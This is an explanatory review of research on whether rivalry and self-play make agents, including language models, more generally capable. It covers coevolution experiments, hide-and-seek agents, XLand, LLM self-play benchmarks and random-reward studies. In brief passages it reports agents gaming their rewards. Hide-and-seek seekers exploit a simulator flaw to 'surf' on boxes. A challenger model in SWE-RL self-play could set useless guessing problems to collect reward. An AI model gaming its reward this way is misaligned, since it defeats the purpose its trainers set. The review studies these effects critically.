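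Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved populations of 65,536 sorting networks for up to 5,000 generations. Each network's score was the share of randomly chosen test cases it sorted correctly, and the better-scoring half produced the next generation. The best network evolved this way had 65 steps.

Most of the tests soon became too easy. If 99 out of 100 networks pass a test, it separates only one network from the rest, so it distinguishes 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs. A test that half the networks pass distinguishes 2,500 pairs, which gives selection much more information about which networks are better.

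Hillis therefore let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases that scored a point for every case its network failed. When a flawed network became common, the tests that exposed its flaw spread, which stopped the population from settling on a mediocre design. The best network evolved with this method had 61 steps.

Hillis's experiment directly compares evolution with and without rivals, but the evolved tests, or parasites, were also better matched to the networks' level. He tried two other remedies, varying the tests over time and from place to place, but described only the parasites in detail. The results therefore don't show that the improvement required rivals. The networks also never perceived the parasites. Competition improved a stored procedure that works on any 16 numbers, but it didn't produce anything that reasons.

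### Parasites that respond

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) came much closer to isolating the effect of a responsive rival. The study used Avida, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves with occasional errors. A "host" program obtains resources by computing any of nine logical functions. Its only built-in logical operation is NAND, so it has to build the other functions from that. A function's complexity is measured by the number of NANDs it needs, from one to five. Hosts get no more resources for computing harder functions than easy ones. A parasite can infect a host if the two share at least one function, and it then takes 80% of the host's processing time.

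The most complex function, which checks whether two bits are equal, evolved in 17 of the 50 runs with parasites and in none of the 50 runs without them.

The parasites evolved to perform four or five functions each, including some that the hosts had already abandoned, so hosts could not escape by switching back and forth between two simple functions. They had to find a function that few parasites performed, which was usually a more complex one.

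Further experiments removed parts of this process:

| What the hosts faced | How complex their functions became |
|---|---|
| No parasites | Least complex |
| A single parasite type, in alternating rounds with a single host type | About the same as with no parasites |
| A varied mix of parasites, frozen halfway through an earlier run | More complex than with no parasites |
| A replay of the changing parasites from an earlier run | More complex than with no parasites |
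| Parasites that evolved in response to the hosts | Most complex |

The frozen parasites provided variety and the replayed ones added change, but neither had as large an effect as parasites that could respond. However, hosts drove the replayed parasites to extinction in 30 runs, compared with 12 in the original experiment, and those hosts were then under no pressure to change. The replay also didn't keep the difficulty matched, because the recorded parasites had adapted to a different population of hosts. The experiment therefore shows that variety and change were not enough to produce the full effect, but it can't separate the effect of a rival's response from that of the matched difficulty that comes with it.

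Zaman and colleagues cite an earlier Avida experiment without parasites, in which more complex functions earned larger rewards. The most complex function evolved in 23 of 50 populations. A suitable series of rewards can therefore replace rivals, although in that experiment a person had to design it.

Most hosts still performed only one function at the end, because each extra function exposed them to more parasites. The parasites, however, became generalists. Mutations that exchanged one function for another were more than ten times as common in these hosts as in hosts that evolved alone, which made their descendants more adaptable. But an individual host could not work out a new function when a parasite attacked.

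### More neurons for social dilemmas

In Avida, the presence of rivals selected for more complex functions. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012), McNally, Brown and Jackson studied whether social partners can also select for larger neural networks. They simulated populations of 50 individuals, each with a small network that took both players' latest payoffs as input and gave a probability of cooperating. Mutations could add neurons, up to ten for calculation and ten for memory, but each neuron reduced the individual's fitness.

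The individuals played either a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a repeated snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same snow. Each would rather the other cleared it, but clearing it alone is better than staying stuck. The researchers ran ten simulations of each game for 50,000 generations.

The measure of selection for intelligence was the covariance between fitness and number of neurons, which is positive when individuals with more neurons tend to have more offspring. In the prisoner's dilemma, this selection was strongest when cooperation was starting to spread, because a network with some memory could cooperate with cooperators and avoid exploitation by defectors. When cooperation became very common, individuals that always cooperated could do well without any neurons. Defectors then exploited them, and the cycle started again.

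In the snowdrift game, selection for neurons also grew stronger as more individuals used responsive strategies similar to tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. McNally and colleagues interpret the pattern as an arms race in which complex strategies favour other complex strategies that can outwit them.

The simulations support the idea that social partners can give extra memory a net benefit. But the partners evolved in every simulation, and a fixed mixture of strategies might have favoured memory just as strongly. Each population also played only one game. A larger network could behave in more complex ways, but the number of neurons doesn't show whether that behaviour would help in an unfamiliar game.

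### Programs that fight every earlier champion

A more recent experiment, *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), directly measured performance against unfamiliar opponents. It evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called "warriors" share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A warrior might scatter fatal instructions through the memory, copy itself to many places, or search for its opponent before attacking. The title refers to Red Queen dynamics, the continual adaptation needed just to keep level with rivals that are also adapting.

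The procedure starts with one warrior, w₀. In round *t*, it searches for a new warrior that does best against all the earlier champions:

w_t = the *w* that maximises the expected value of Fitness(*w*; w₀, …, w_{t−1}).

A warrior earns points while it survives, and earns them faster when fewer opponents are left. If two warriors fight for 2 points and one crashes the other halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the other gets 0.5.

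A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes the first candidates and then revises them without seeing how they performed. The search groups candidates by how many processes they launch and how much memory they use, and keeps the best in each group. This preserves unusual designs that may be weak now but lead to something better. A warrior never changes after becoming champion, so each round's opponents are fixed and the rivalry is between successive champions.

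For comparison, the researchers ran a single round of selection against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 283 of these, at least one of the resulting programs won or tied. But the average program beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors, so selection against one opponent had produced a large collection of specialists.

The researchers then ran the full procedure from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human ones. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied more of the human warriors, and one of the best programs beat about 80% of them. Champions from separate runs also became more alike in how well they did against each human warrior, although their code did not become more alike. This convergence was weak and visible only across many runs. Kumar and colleagues compare it to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

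The result is good evidence that a sequence of rivals can produce broader ability than a single fixed opponent, but it is less clear why. Later champions had faced more and tougher opponents, but they also came from more searching, because each round could start from the previous champions. The researchers didn't spend the same amount of searching on a fixed, varied set of human-written warriors, which would have shown whether the opponents needed to evolve.

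They did vary how many earlier champions each new warrior faced. Generality rose even when each new warrior faced only the latest champion, though the champions then formed many more rock-paper-scissors cycles. So a small but changing set of opponents was enough to produce some generality.

This generality may not have required any knowledge of the opponent. The most successful warriors tended to launch many processes, and an opponent must stop all of them to win. This makes a warrior hard to destroy whichever opponent it faces, much as choosing at random in rock-paper-scissors makes a player hard to exploit. Selection for performance against many rivals can therefore favour durability instead of reasoning.

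### A curriculum that nobody designed

Researchers who train neural networks call the sequence of challenges that rivals create an "autocurriculum". *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a one-player version of Go, in which the player tries to surround as much of the board as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a player who discovers this has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns the same board into a game that has occupied people for millennia.

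In an autocurriculum, each player's improvement changes what the other needs to learn. Self-play also keeps the opponent at a suitable level, because a copy of the learner is about as strong as the learner. Leibo and colleagues warn that the challenges may simply repeat, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their paper develops the idea of autocurricula but doesn't test it in an experiment.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) give an example from a simulated game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse, and neither team earned points for using objects.

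At first, the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes and locking them in place before the seekers could move. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders soon responded by dragging the ramps away and locking them.

The researchers expected this to be the end, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers found a flaw in the simulated physics. They could climb onto a box, hold it, and "surf" on it across the floor to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

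These strategies respond to each other so neatly that it is tempting to credit rivalry alone. But when the researchers kept the rivals and reduced the variety of the games, fewer strategies appeared:

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
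| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

The table shows that rivals alone were not enough, but it doesn't show that they were necessary. Testing that would require a condition such as training hiders against seekers that never learn. Baker and colleagues instead compared hide-and-seek with curiosity-driven training, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen. Curious agents moved the boxes a lot when the reward depended only on where the boxes were, but much less when it depended on everything the agents could observe. In hide-and-seek, competition directed the agents towards useful objects without anyone specifying which details mattered. But the curious agents had a different goal as well as no rivals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

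### Does hide-and-seek teach anything else?

To test whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything general, the researchers gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They trained the agents further on each task and compared them with agents that had started from curiosity-driven training or from scratch.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at tracking how many boxes had disappeared behind each side of a wall. The last task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Although the hide-and-seek agents had built shelters throughout their training, they learned this task more slowly than agents that started from scratch and ended up no better.

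Training through later stages of hide-and-seek didn't consistently improve performance on other tasks either. Agents from the sixth stage were about 20% better than those from the first at locking a box and returning. But agents from the first stage, who had only learned to run and chase, were the best at tracking hidden boxes. The stage made little difference on the building tasks. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek for the agents to reuse them in further training. An impressive series of strategies is therefore poor evidence of general ability, even within the same simulated world.

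### Many games at once

XLand, a simulated world from the AI company DeepMind, greatly increased the variety of the tasks. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents there with varied landscapes, goals and fellow players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while staying near a yellow one, or to keep another player in view. Other games rewarded cooperation.

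The training procedure chose tasks to suit each agent. It might reject a task as too easy if the agent scored more than 450 out of 900 in any of ten attempts, or as too hard if the agent couldn't reliably beat a player making random moves. The researchers trained five generations of agents in turn, and the best agent from each became a possible fellow player for the next.

The final agents could score in every test task that a person could solve. These tasks combined landscapes, games and fellow players that the agents had not met in training. The agents also coped with hand-made versions of games such as capture the flag. They generalized much more broadly than the hide-and-seek agents, but their training combined rivals, variety and matched difficulty, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rivals.

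Removing the selection of tasks reduced performance by about 65%, on a measure that emphasises an agent's weaker games. Training with rivals and varied tasks therefore worked much less well when the difficulty wasn't matched to the agent. A follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), also found that agents learned more efficiently from tasks chosen to suit them than from random ones. But neither comparison measures the effect of rivals, and Stooke and colleagues report no version of the training without other players.

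One of their tests shows that two sides can appear to be in an arms race even when neither is learning from the other. They took 13 versions of an agent from different points in the last generation's training and had every pair play hide-and-seek. Later versions first got better at hiding, then at seeking, and the lead changed several times. Yet these versions had never trained against each other, and hide-and-seek wasn't among their training games. The researchers suggest that the agents had picked up the relevant skills in other games, some of which involved watching another player.

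The agents' behaviour on unfamiliar puzzles also suggests what kind of generality they had. In one puzzle, an agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. A person could see that the purple cube must go in the middle. The agent kept rearranging the cubes for much of a minute until it happened on an arrangement that worked, then stopped. Its observations didn't include the score, so it must have recognised the solution by looking. This kind of trial and error is useful in many situations not seen in training, but it falls short of working out the answer in advance.

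### The missing comparison

Experiments on trained agents have tested the effects of removing variety or matched difficulty more carefully than the effect of removing rivals. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of rivals in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*. They trained some drones by having them race each other and others alone, using the same simulator, random variations and hardware for both groups.

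The drones that had raced each other learned to overtake and block. They flew better than the drones that trained alone, especially around obstacles, and their skills transferred more reliably from the simulator to real flight. They also coped to some extent with opponents they hadn't met in training. But they were rewarded for winning the race, while the drones that trained alone were rewarded for progress along a prescribed route, so some of the advantage may have come from the freedom to find a better route.

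A replay like the one in Avida could separate these explanations. Pasumarti and colleagues could save a drone's opponents at each stage of its training, then train a new drone against them with the same reward for winning. The new drone would face similar variety, and the difficulty would stay roughly matched if it learned at a similar rate, but the opponents would not adapt to it. If it raced just as well against unfamiliar opponents, training would not need rivals that adapt to the learner.

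## Does playing against itself make a language model reason better elsewhere?

A language model has learned from a huge amount of human text before it plays its first game, unlike the hide-and-seek agents, which started with no skills. Researchers have recently trained language models on competitive games, then tested them on mathematics, science and logic problems that involve no opponent. If the models improve, competition in a narrow setting may have produced more general reasoning, but the improvement could also come from practice, good examples to imitate, or abilities that the model already had and rarely used.

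### One model on both sides

In self-play, a single language model takes both sides of a two-player game. A program describes the position in words, and the model writes out its reasoning and ends with a move. The program then gives the model the new position and asks it to move for the other player. At the end, the winning side receives a reward of 1 and the losing side −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. Training makes the winning side's text more likely and the losing side's less likely, without any check on whether the reasoning was sound. As in other self-play, the opponent improves along with the model.

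In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having them play against themselves at noughts and crosses, a negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. Suppose each poker player has put in one chip, and the opponent bets another. A player with the lowest card can't win, so calling loses two chips and folding loses one. The models learned to write out calculations like this before they moved.

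One side of a game often has an advantage, so the training procedure subtracts the average result for that game and side from each result. If the first player averages 0.2, for example, a win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing any reasoning, and their score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%.

With the correction, self-play improved all five models the researchers tested. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same models to imitate 25,000 records of winning play by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. "Base" models have had little or no training in following instructions.

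| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, almost as much as training on all three games together. This casts some doubt on the idea that increasingly complex rivals drive the improvement, because a three-card game leaves little room for complex strategies.

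### An opponent at the right level

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that didn't learn. Performance collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Training against two fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, worked better, but the gains soon levelled off and stayed smaller than those from self-play.

After 16 training steps, the model in training won none of its games against Gemini, and after 384 steps it won 62.5%. In self-play, it won 51% to 52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take the rising score against Gemini as a sign that the model was exploiting fixed weaknesses, but the model could also have been getting better at the games in general. A model that loses every game also learns little, because it gets the same reward whatever it does. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using an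 opponent of matched strength, but it doesn't separate the effect of matched strength from the effect of the opponent adapting, as the experiment with replayed parasites in Avida partly did.

To find out what carried over to mathematics, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4.1, look for three kinds of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. Looking for patterns appeared in 35% of games and 45% of solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

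These figures show that the same habits occur in both places, but not that the games taught them. Case analysis is common in mathematical texts, so the model had probably learned it before it played poker.

The game results also suggest that the model had abilities it wasn't using. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of games of noughts and crosses, while a program that moved at random won 24.5%. Poor strategy alone can hardly explain why the model did worse than random play, so it may often have made illegal moves or failed to give a usable answer. An instruction-tuned model with no training on these games averaged 57.6% over six games, close to the 59.5% that the base model reached after self-play. Some of the benefit of self-play may have come from learning to give valid answers.

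### Games against ordinary problems

*SPIRAL* compares self-play with imitating games, but not with studying ordinary problems. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared self-play with studying ordinary problems, using many more games. They had a language model invent games within fixed templates. In one, a player loses by completing a square of a single colour, and in another, the winning hand is the one closest to a target sum without exceeding it. A second model then wrote its own version of each game from the same rules, and the researchers rejected any game for which the two versions gave different results. The remaining games and SPIRAL's three made up 29 families.

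The smaller models first imitated Qwen3-32B as it played both sides of the full set of games and explained its moves. Other copies imitated the same teacher on SPIRAL's three games alone, or on ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics. Each copy received the same amount of text. The models that had imitated the full set of games were then trained further through self-play. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks.

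| Model | Before training | Ordinary problems | SPIRAL's three games | 29 game families | 29 families, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Imitating a teacher added 17 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, and self-play added another 2.4. The teacher did not learn while it played, so no player was adapting to another during the imitation stage. Almost nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came without interactive competition.

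The wider set of games beat ordinary problems by 1.7 to 3.3 points on three of the models. On Mistral-Nemo, ordinary problems did better by 5.8 points, and SPIRAL's three games slightly lowered the score. So games are a good source of examples for some models, but they are not reliably better than other sources.

Games still helped Qwen3-4B-Base more with mathematics than ordinary problems did (45.7 against 40.6), even though 43% of the ordinary problems came from competition mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the invented games gave practice in arithmetic, since some score hands by sums or remainders.

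The teacher's explanations were essential. When the researchers removed them and kept only the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell from 45.5 to 28.8, and the other models' scores fell even more. With this training, the models began almost every benchmark answer with the final result, and the three larger ones often put it in square brackets, as if it were a move in a game.

The variety of games mattered more than the number of game records. With the number of records fixed, going from 4 to 23 families of games raised the average score from 59.1 to 63.5, with the largest gain between 4 and 8 families. With all 29 families, the score reached 62.3 after about 1,000 records and then stayed flat. Similarly, the networks that had to infer prices learned a general way to do so once they had seen enough shops. Both results come from imitation, without rivals.

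### How much did self-play add?

Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, depending on the model. The gain also depended on the averaging procedure. SPIRAL's procedure keeps a separate running average for each version of a game and each side. With hundreds of versions, each one comes up only a few times, so the averages are unreliable. When this procedure was used on the larger set of games, self-play added only 0.2 points to Qwen3-4B-Base's score and slightly lowered the scores of GLM and Mistral-Nemo.

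The larger gains came from a procedure that combines two estimates of the expected result. One is the average from other recent plays of the same game, and the other is a prediction from results across all the games. If the first estimate is 0.5 and the second is 0.1, the researchers' equal weighting gives an expected result of 0.3. A win then counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3, before a further adjustment for how good the position was. The opponent is the same under both procedures, so an adapting rival alone does not guarantee better reasoning.

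Training on a larger set of games also helped keep the contests informative by limiting draws. When the models played only SPIRAL's three games, draws rose from roughly 10% of games to between 25% and 31%. On the larger set, they stayed at about 15% or below. But Li and colleagues didn't give a comparison group the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, so the 2.4-point gain measures the effect of further self-play training as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of having an opponent.

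### Learning from games without playing them

Two other experiments suggest that a language model can benefit from games without facing a rival. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used self-play to train separate programs on four board games. These programs looked ahead before each move. The researchers turned the programs' decisions into written explanations that compared the chosen move with an alternative and a likely reply.

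During training, the language model wrote its own answer to each position but never played against an opponent. The training procedure compared its words with the predictions of a frozen copy of the model that could see the explanation. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6.

Most of that gain didn't require a skilled player. Training on positions and moves from a simple program that followed fixed rules, didn't look ahead and involved no rivalry still raised the score to 33.9, which accounts for 9.8 of the 12.5 points. Adding variants of the rules without lengthening the training raised the score from 36.6 to 39.2, about as much as replacing the simple program with the skilled players did.

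The same method did not help every model. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at about 19, and Qwen3-8B stayed at about 75 when it could reason at length before answering.

The other experiment is ViGaL, by Xie and others, which Liu and colleagues cite as showing that reinforcement learning on single-player visual games can improve mathematical reasoning without any mathematics in training. Transfer from games therefore doesn't require an opponent, although an opponent may still be a convenient source of new positions.

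### Shortcuts that win games

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that plain self-play may teach tricks that work only in the game, because its reward depends only on who wins. For example, knowing that a king beats a queen can help in poker but not in algebra, while listing the possible cases and calculating the expected gain from each is useful in both.

They therefore had GPT-4 read the model's reasoning and score it in two ways. One score, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the reasoning relies on general concepts and methods. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops coherently during the game. The training signal becomes

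A = (result − average result) × φ + 0.2 × ψ.

Suppose a win counts as 0.8 after subtracting the average. If φ is 0.5 and ψ is 1, the signal is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the model won with tricks that work only in that game, φ and ψ are both 0 and the win has no effect.

On SPIRAL's eight benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 33.1 before training, 37.5 after plain self-play and 43.3 after self-play with the two scores. But the evidence that plain self-play taught only shortcuts is weak. Human judges rated how abstract the models' reasoning was from 1 to 5, giving the untrained model 2.48, plain self-play 3.24 and self-play with the two scores 4.06. So plain self-play also made the reasoning more general, but by less. The further improvement came from GPT-4's judgement of good reasoning, which is outside supervision rather than competition.

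The rerun of SPIRAL is perhaps the more important result. Plain self-play added 4.4 points, about half of them from a single benchmark, compared with 10.5 in the original experiment. Some of the tests are also very small. The new method raised the untrained model's score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition benchmark, from 10% to 20%, which is three more correct answers.

### Rewards that contain no information

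A more serious objection, which applies to much of the research on reinforcement learning for reasoning, is that random rewards can also improve a model's score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at random. Its score on the benchmark MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. So an improvement after training on game results doesn't prove that the games taught the model anything.

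Researchers still disagree about the cause of the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three explanations. One is that clipping, a standard limit on the size of each training update, strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The third is that the gains depend on how strong the model was to begin with, and that they also occur outside the Qwen family.

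The gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards did little for a Llama model or made it worse. On LiveMathBench, where memorisation doesn't seem to explain the results, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small improvement on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The model may only have learned to present its answers in the expected form.

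*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that when a model is trained with random rewards, the prompt draws out useful behaviour the model can already produce, and some of the rewards happen to reinforce it. This explanation doesn't depend on memorised tests. In the paper's experiments, OLMo-2 trained with random rewards on questions made of meaningless text, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

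Liu and colleagues reply that their model failed to improve against random opponents, so uninformative rewards can't explain SPIRAL's results. But good moves still win more often against a random opponent, so those rewards did contain information. Replacing the game results with coin tosses would be a fairer test. Their stronger reply is that self-play worked better than playing against Gemini, which shouldn't have happened if any reward would work.

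Results across models still suggest that the gains from self-play depend heavily on earlier training. Self-play added about 10 points to SPIRAL's two Qwen base models but only 2 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Octothinker, a Llama-based model with extra training in mathematics, gained 8. Li and colleagues also found larger gains in their two Qwen models than in the other two. Self-play may mostly make a model use methods it had already learned from people. If so, these results don't show whether competition could produce those methods.

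Differences in testing make the gains harder to interpret. On MATH-500, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.4 in SPIRAL, 65.8 in Feng and colleagues' experiment, 63.2 in Li and colleagues' and 56.4 in Molfetta and colleagues'. This 17-point range is larger than most of the improvements from self-play. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed several studies of reinforcement learning, argue that a trained model should at least beat the original with a better prompt, such as one with a few worked examples.

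### Stronger and larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current systems. The gains were smaller for models that already reasoned well. SPIRAL added only 1.4 points to DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason from a stronger model. The gain may be small partly because the distilled model already scored about 90% on two of the eight benchmarks, which left little room for improvement.

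*SPADE* (2026) describes self-play in which a model of about 30 billion parameters has two roles, writing new environments and learning by acting in them. The environments become more demanding as the agent improves. At this size, the method beat the strongest alternative with fixed environments by an average of 5.3 points. Partial and non-adaptive versions did worse, so adjusting the tasks to the learner seems to help larger models too, even without an opponent trying to win.

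## Why does competition often stop producing more capable agents?

Self-play keeps an opponent at the learner's level, but a learner can keep beating its rivals without becoming more capable overall. In cycling, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so strategies keep replacing one another and populations lose old skills. In disengagement, one side wins every time, and the results no longer show which candidates are better. Rivals can also settle into a mediocre stalemate that neither side has a reason to leave.

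### Games played with numbers

In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) reproduced such failures in games where each player is one or more numbers. Higher numbers are better, so an experimenter can see whether a population is really improving, but selection depends only on who beats whom.

In the simplest game, each player is a number and the higher number wins. Suppose two populations compete with each other, each number is the count of ones in a string of 100 binary digits, and mutations flip digits at random. If one population's numbers run from 75 to 85 and the other's from 55 to 65, every member of the first beats every member of the second. All members of each population then have the same score, so selection can't favour the better ones. Mutations continue, though, and a random flip in a string with 80 ones has an 80% chance of removing a one.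 Both populations therefore drift down towards 50 until they overlap and selection starts working again.

Cycling appears when each player has two numbers and the winner is whoever is higher on the number where the two players are closest. Suppose A is (2, 9), B is (6, 8) and C is (3, 6). A beats B by 9 to 8 on the second number, B beats C by 8 to 6 on the second, and C beats A by 3 to 2 on the first. If B starts as champion, A will replace it and C will then replace A, so the champion's total falls from 14 to 11 to 9 even though each new champion beat the previous one.

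A third rule compares players on the number where they differ most. A specialist with (10, 3, 3) then beats an all-rounder with (6, 6, 6), because they differ most on the first number. Selection rewards one outstanding ability, so good all-rounders don't evolve.

These games are less artificial than they look. Bucci and Pollack prove in *Geometrical Aspects of Co-evolution* that a large class of problems in which candidates evolve against each other can be rewritten as games of comparing numbers.

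### Stalemates and unhelpful opponents

Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and two cautious players always draw. A clumsy attack wins 30% of the time and loses the rest, so it averages 0.3 points, less than a draw. A practised attack would win 70% of the time, but selection removes the clumsy attackers before they can improve. Both players stay cautious, and neither learns to attack or defend.

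Blair and Pollack's *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?* describes a related failure, a "collusive" equilibrium, and argues that success may depend more on the task than on the details of the learning method. Backgammon seems to suit this kind of learning. In Pollack and Blair's *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, a network with 4,000 parameters, all starting at zero, learned to play competitively through simple trial and error against the current champion. One plausible reason is that the dice keep forcing players into new positions, which makes a stalemate hard to maintain.

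An opponent can also win without teaching anything useful. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses language-model training in which a "challenger" sets problems for a "solver". The challenger earns most when the solver rarely succeeds, but loses points if all eight of the solver's attempts fail. A sufficiently intelligent challenger can exploit this by setting problems that teach the solver nothing useful. For example, it might ask the solver to guess which of five boxes hides a coin. The solver would succeed 20% of the time, and at least one of eight guesses would be right in 83% of cases, but practice would not improve its guesses.

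### Ratings and cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a general way to separate real progress from going round in circles. They prove that the result of any contest between two players *v* and *w* in such a game is the sum of two parts:

result(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w).

The first part is transitive because it depends only on each player's rating *f*. If A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C. The second part, *c*, is cyclic. It averages to zero for every player, so an advantage over some opponents is offset by a disadvantage against others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a player's average result against the whole population as the rating and proves that this choice makes the split unique.

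Suppose A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. If each agent's average includes a tie against itself, A averages (0 + 4 − 1)/3 = 1, B averages 0, and C averages −1.

| Contest | Actual margin | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B against C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C against A | 1 | −2 | 3 |

A has the highest rating but loses to C because the cyclic part is larger than the difference in their ratings. If the cyclic part were 1 instead of 3, A would beat both others.

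In a purely transitive game, beating the latest champion means beating all the earlier ones too, so self-play makes steady progress. It also prevents disengagement. Under the Elo system, which chess players use for ratings, the chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−αd)),

where *d* is the difference in ratings and α sets the scale. A small improvement raises this chance in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 between equals but only about 0.01 for a player who already wins 99% of the time. Training against a much weaker opponent therefore gives gradient descent almost nothing to work with. Self-play avoids this by keeping the players equal, but when the cyclic part is large, improving against the current opponent can mean getting worse against others.

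### Where the cycles are

How much this matters depends on how cyclic real games are. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each player uses its early moves as a code to tell the other its strategy, and half a Go board has room for about 1,000 bits of this code. The players then look up who should win in a table fixed in advance, and the other player loses on purpose. Nobody would play like this, so the theorem shows that long cycles exist but not that a serious player would run into one.

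The researchers therefore also sampled strategies from real games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and a tiny version of Go. For most games, they used about 1,000 programs that looked ahead by different amounts, some of which were designed to lose. The largest cyclic groups, in which programs beat one another in circles, formed at middling skill. There were many mediocre styles of play, but few ways to play extremely well or badly. A plot of these games, with skill as height and cycling as width, looks like a spinning top.

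On this picture, cycles should become less of a problem as players improve. But the programs in the sample mostly came from the same few search methods, which may have affected the shape. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) also found an exception in programs from AlphaStar, a system that learned the video game *StarCraft II*, where the number of cyclic relationships was strongly correlated with strength.

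### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

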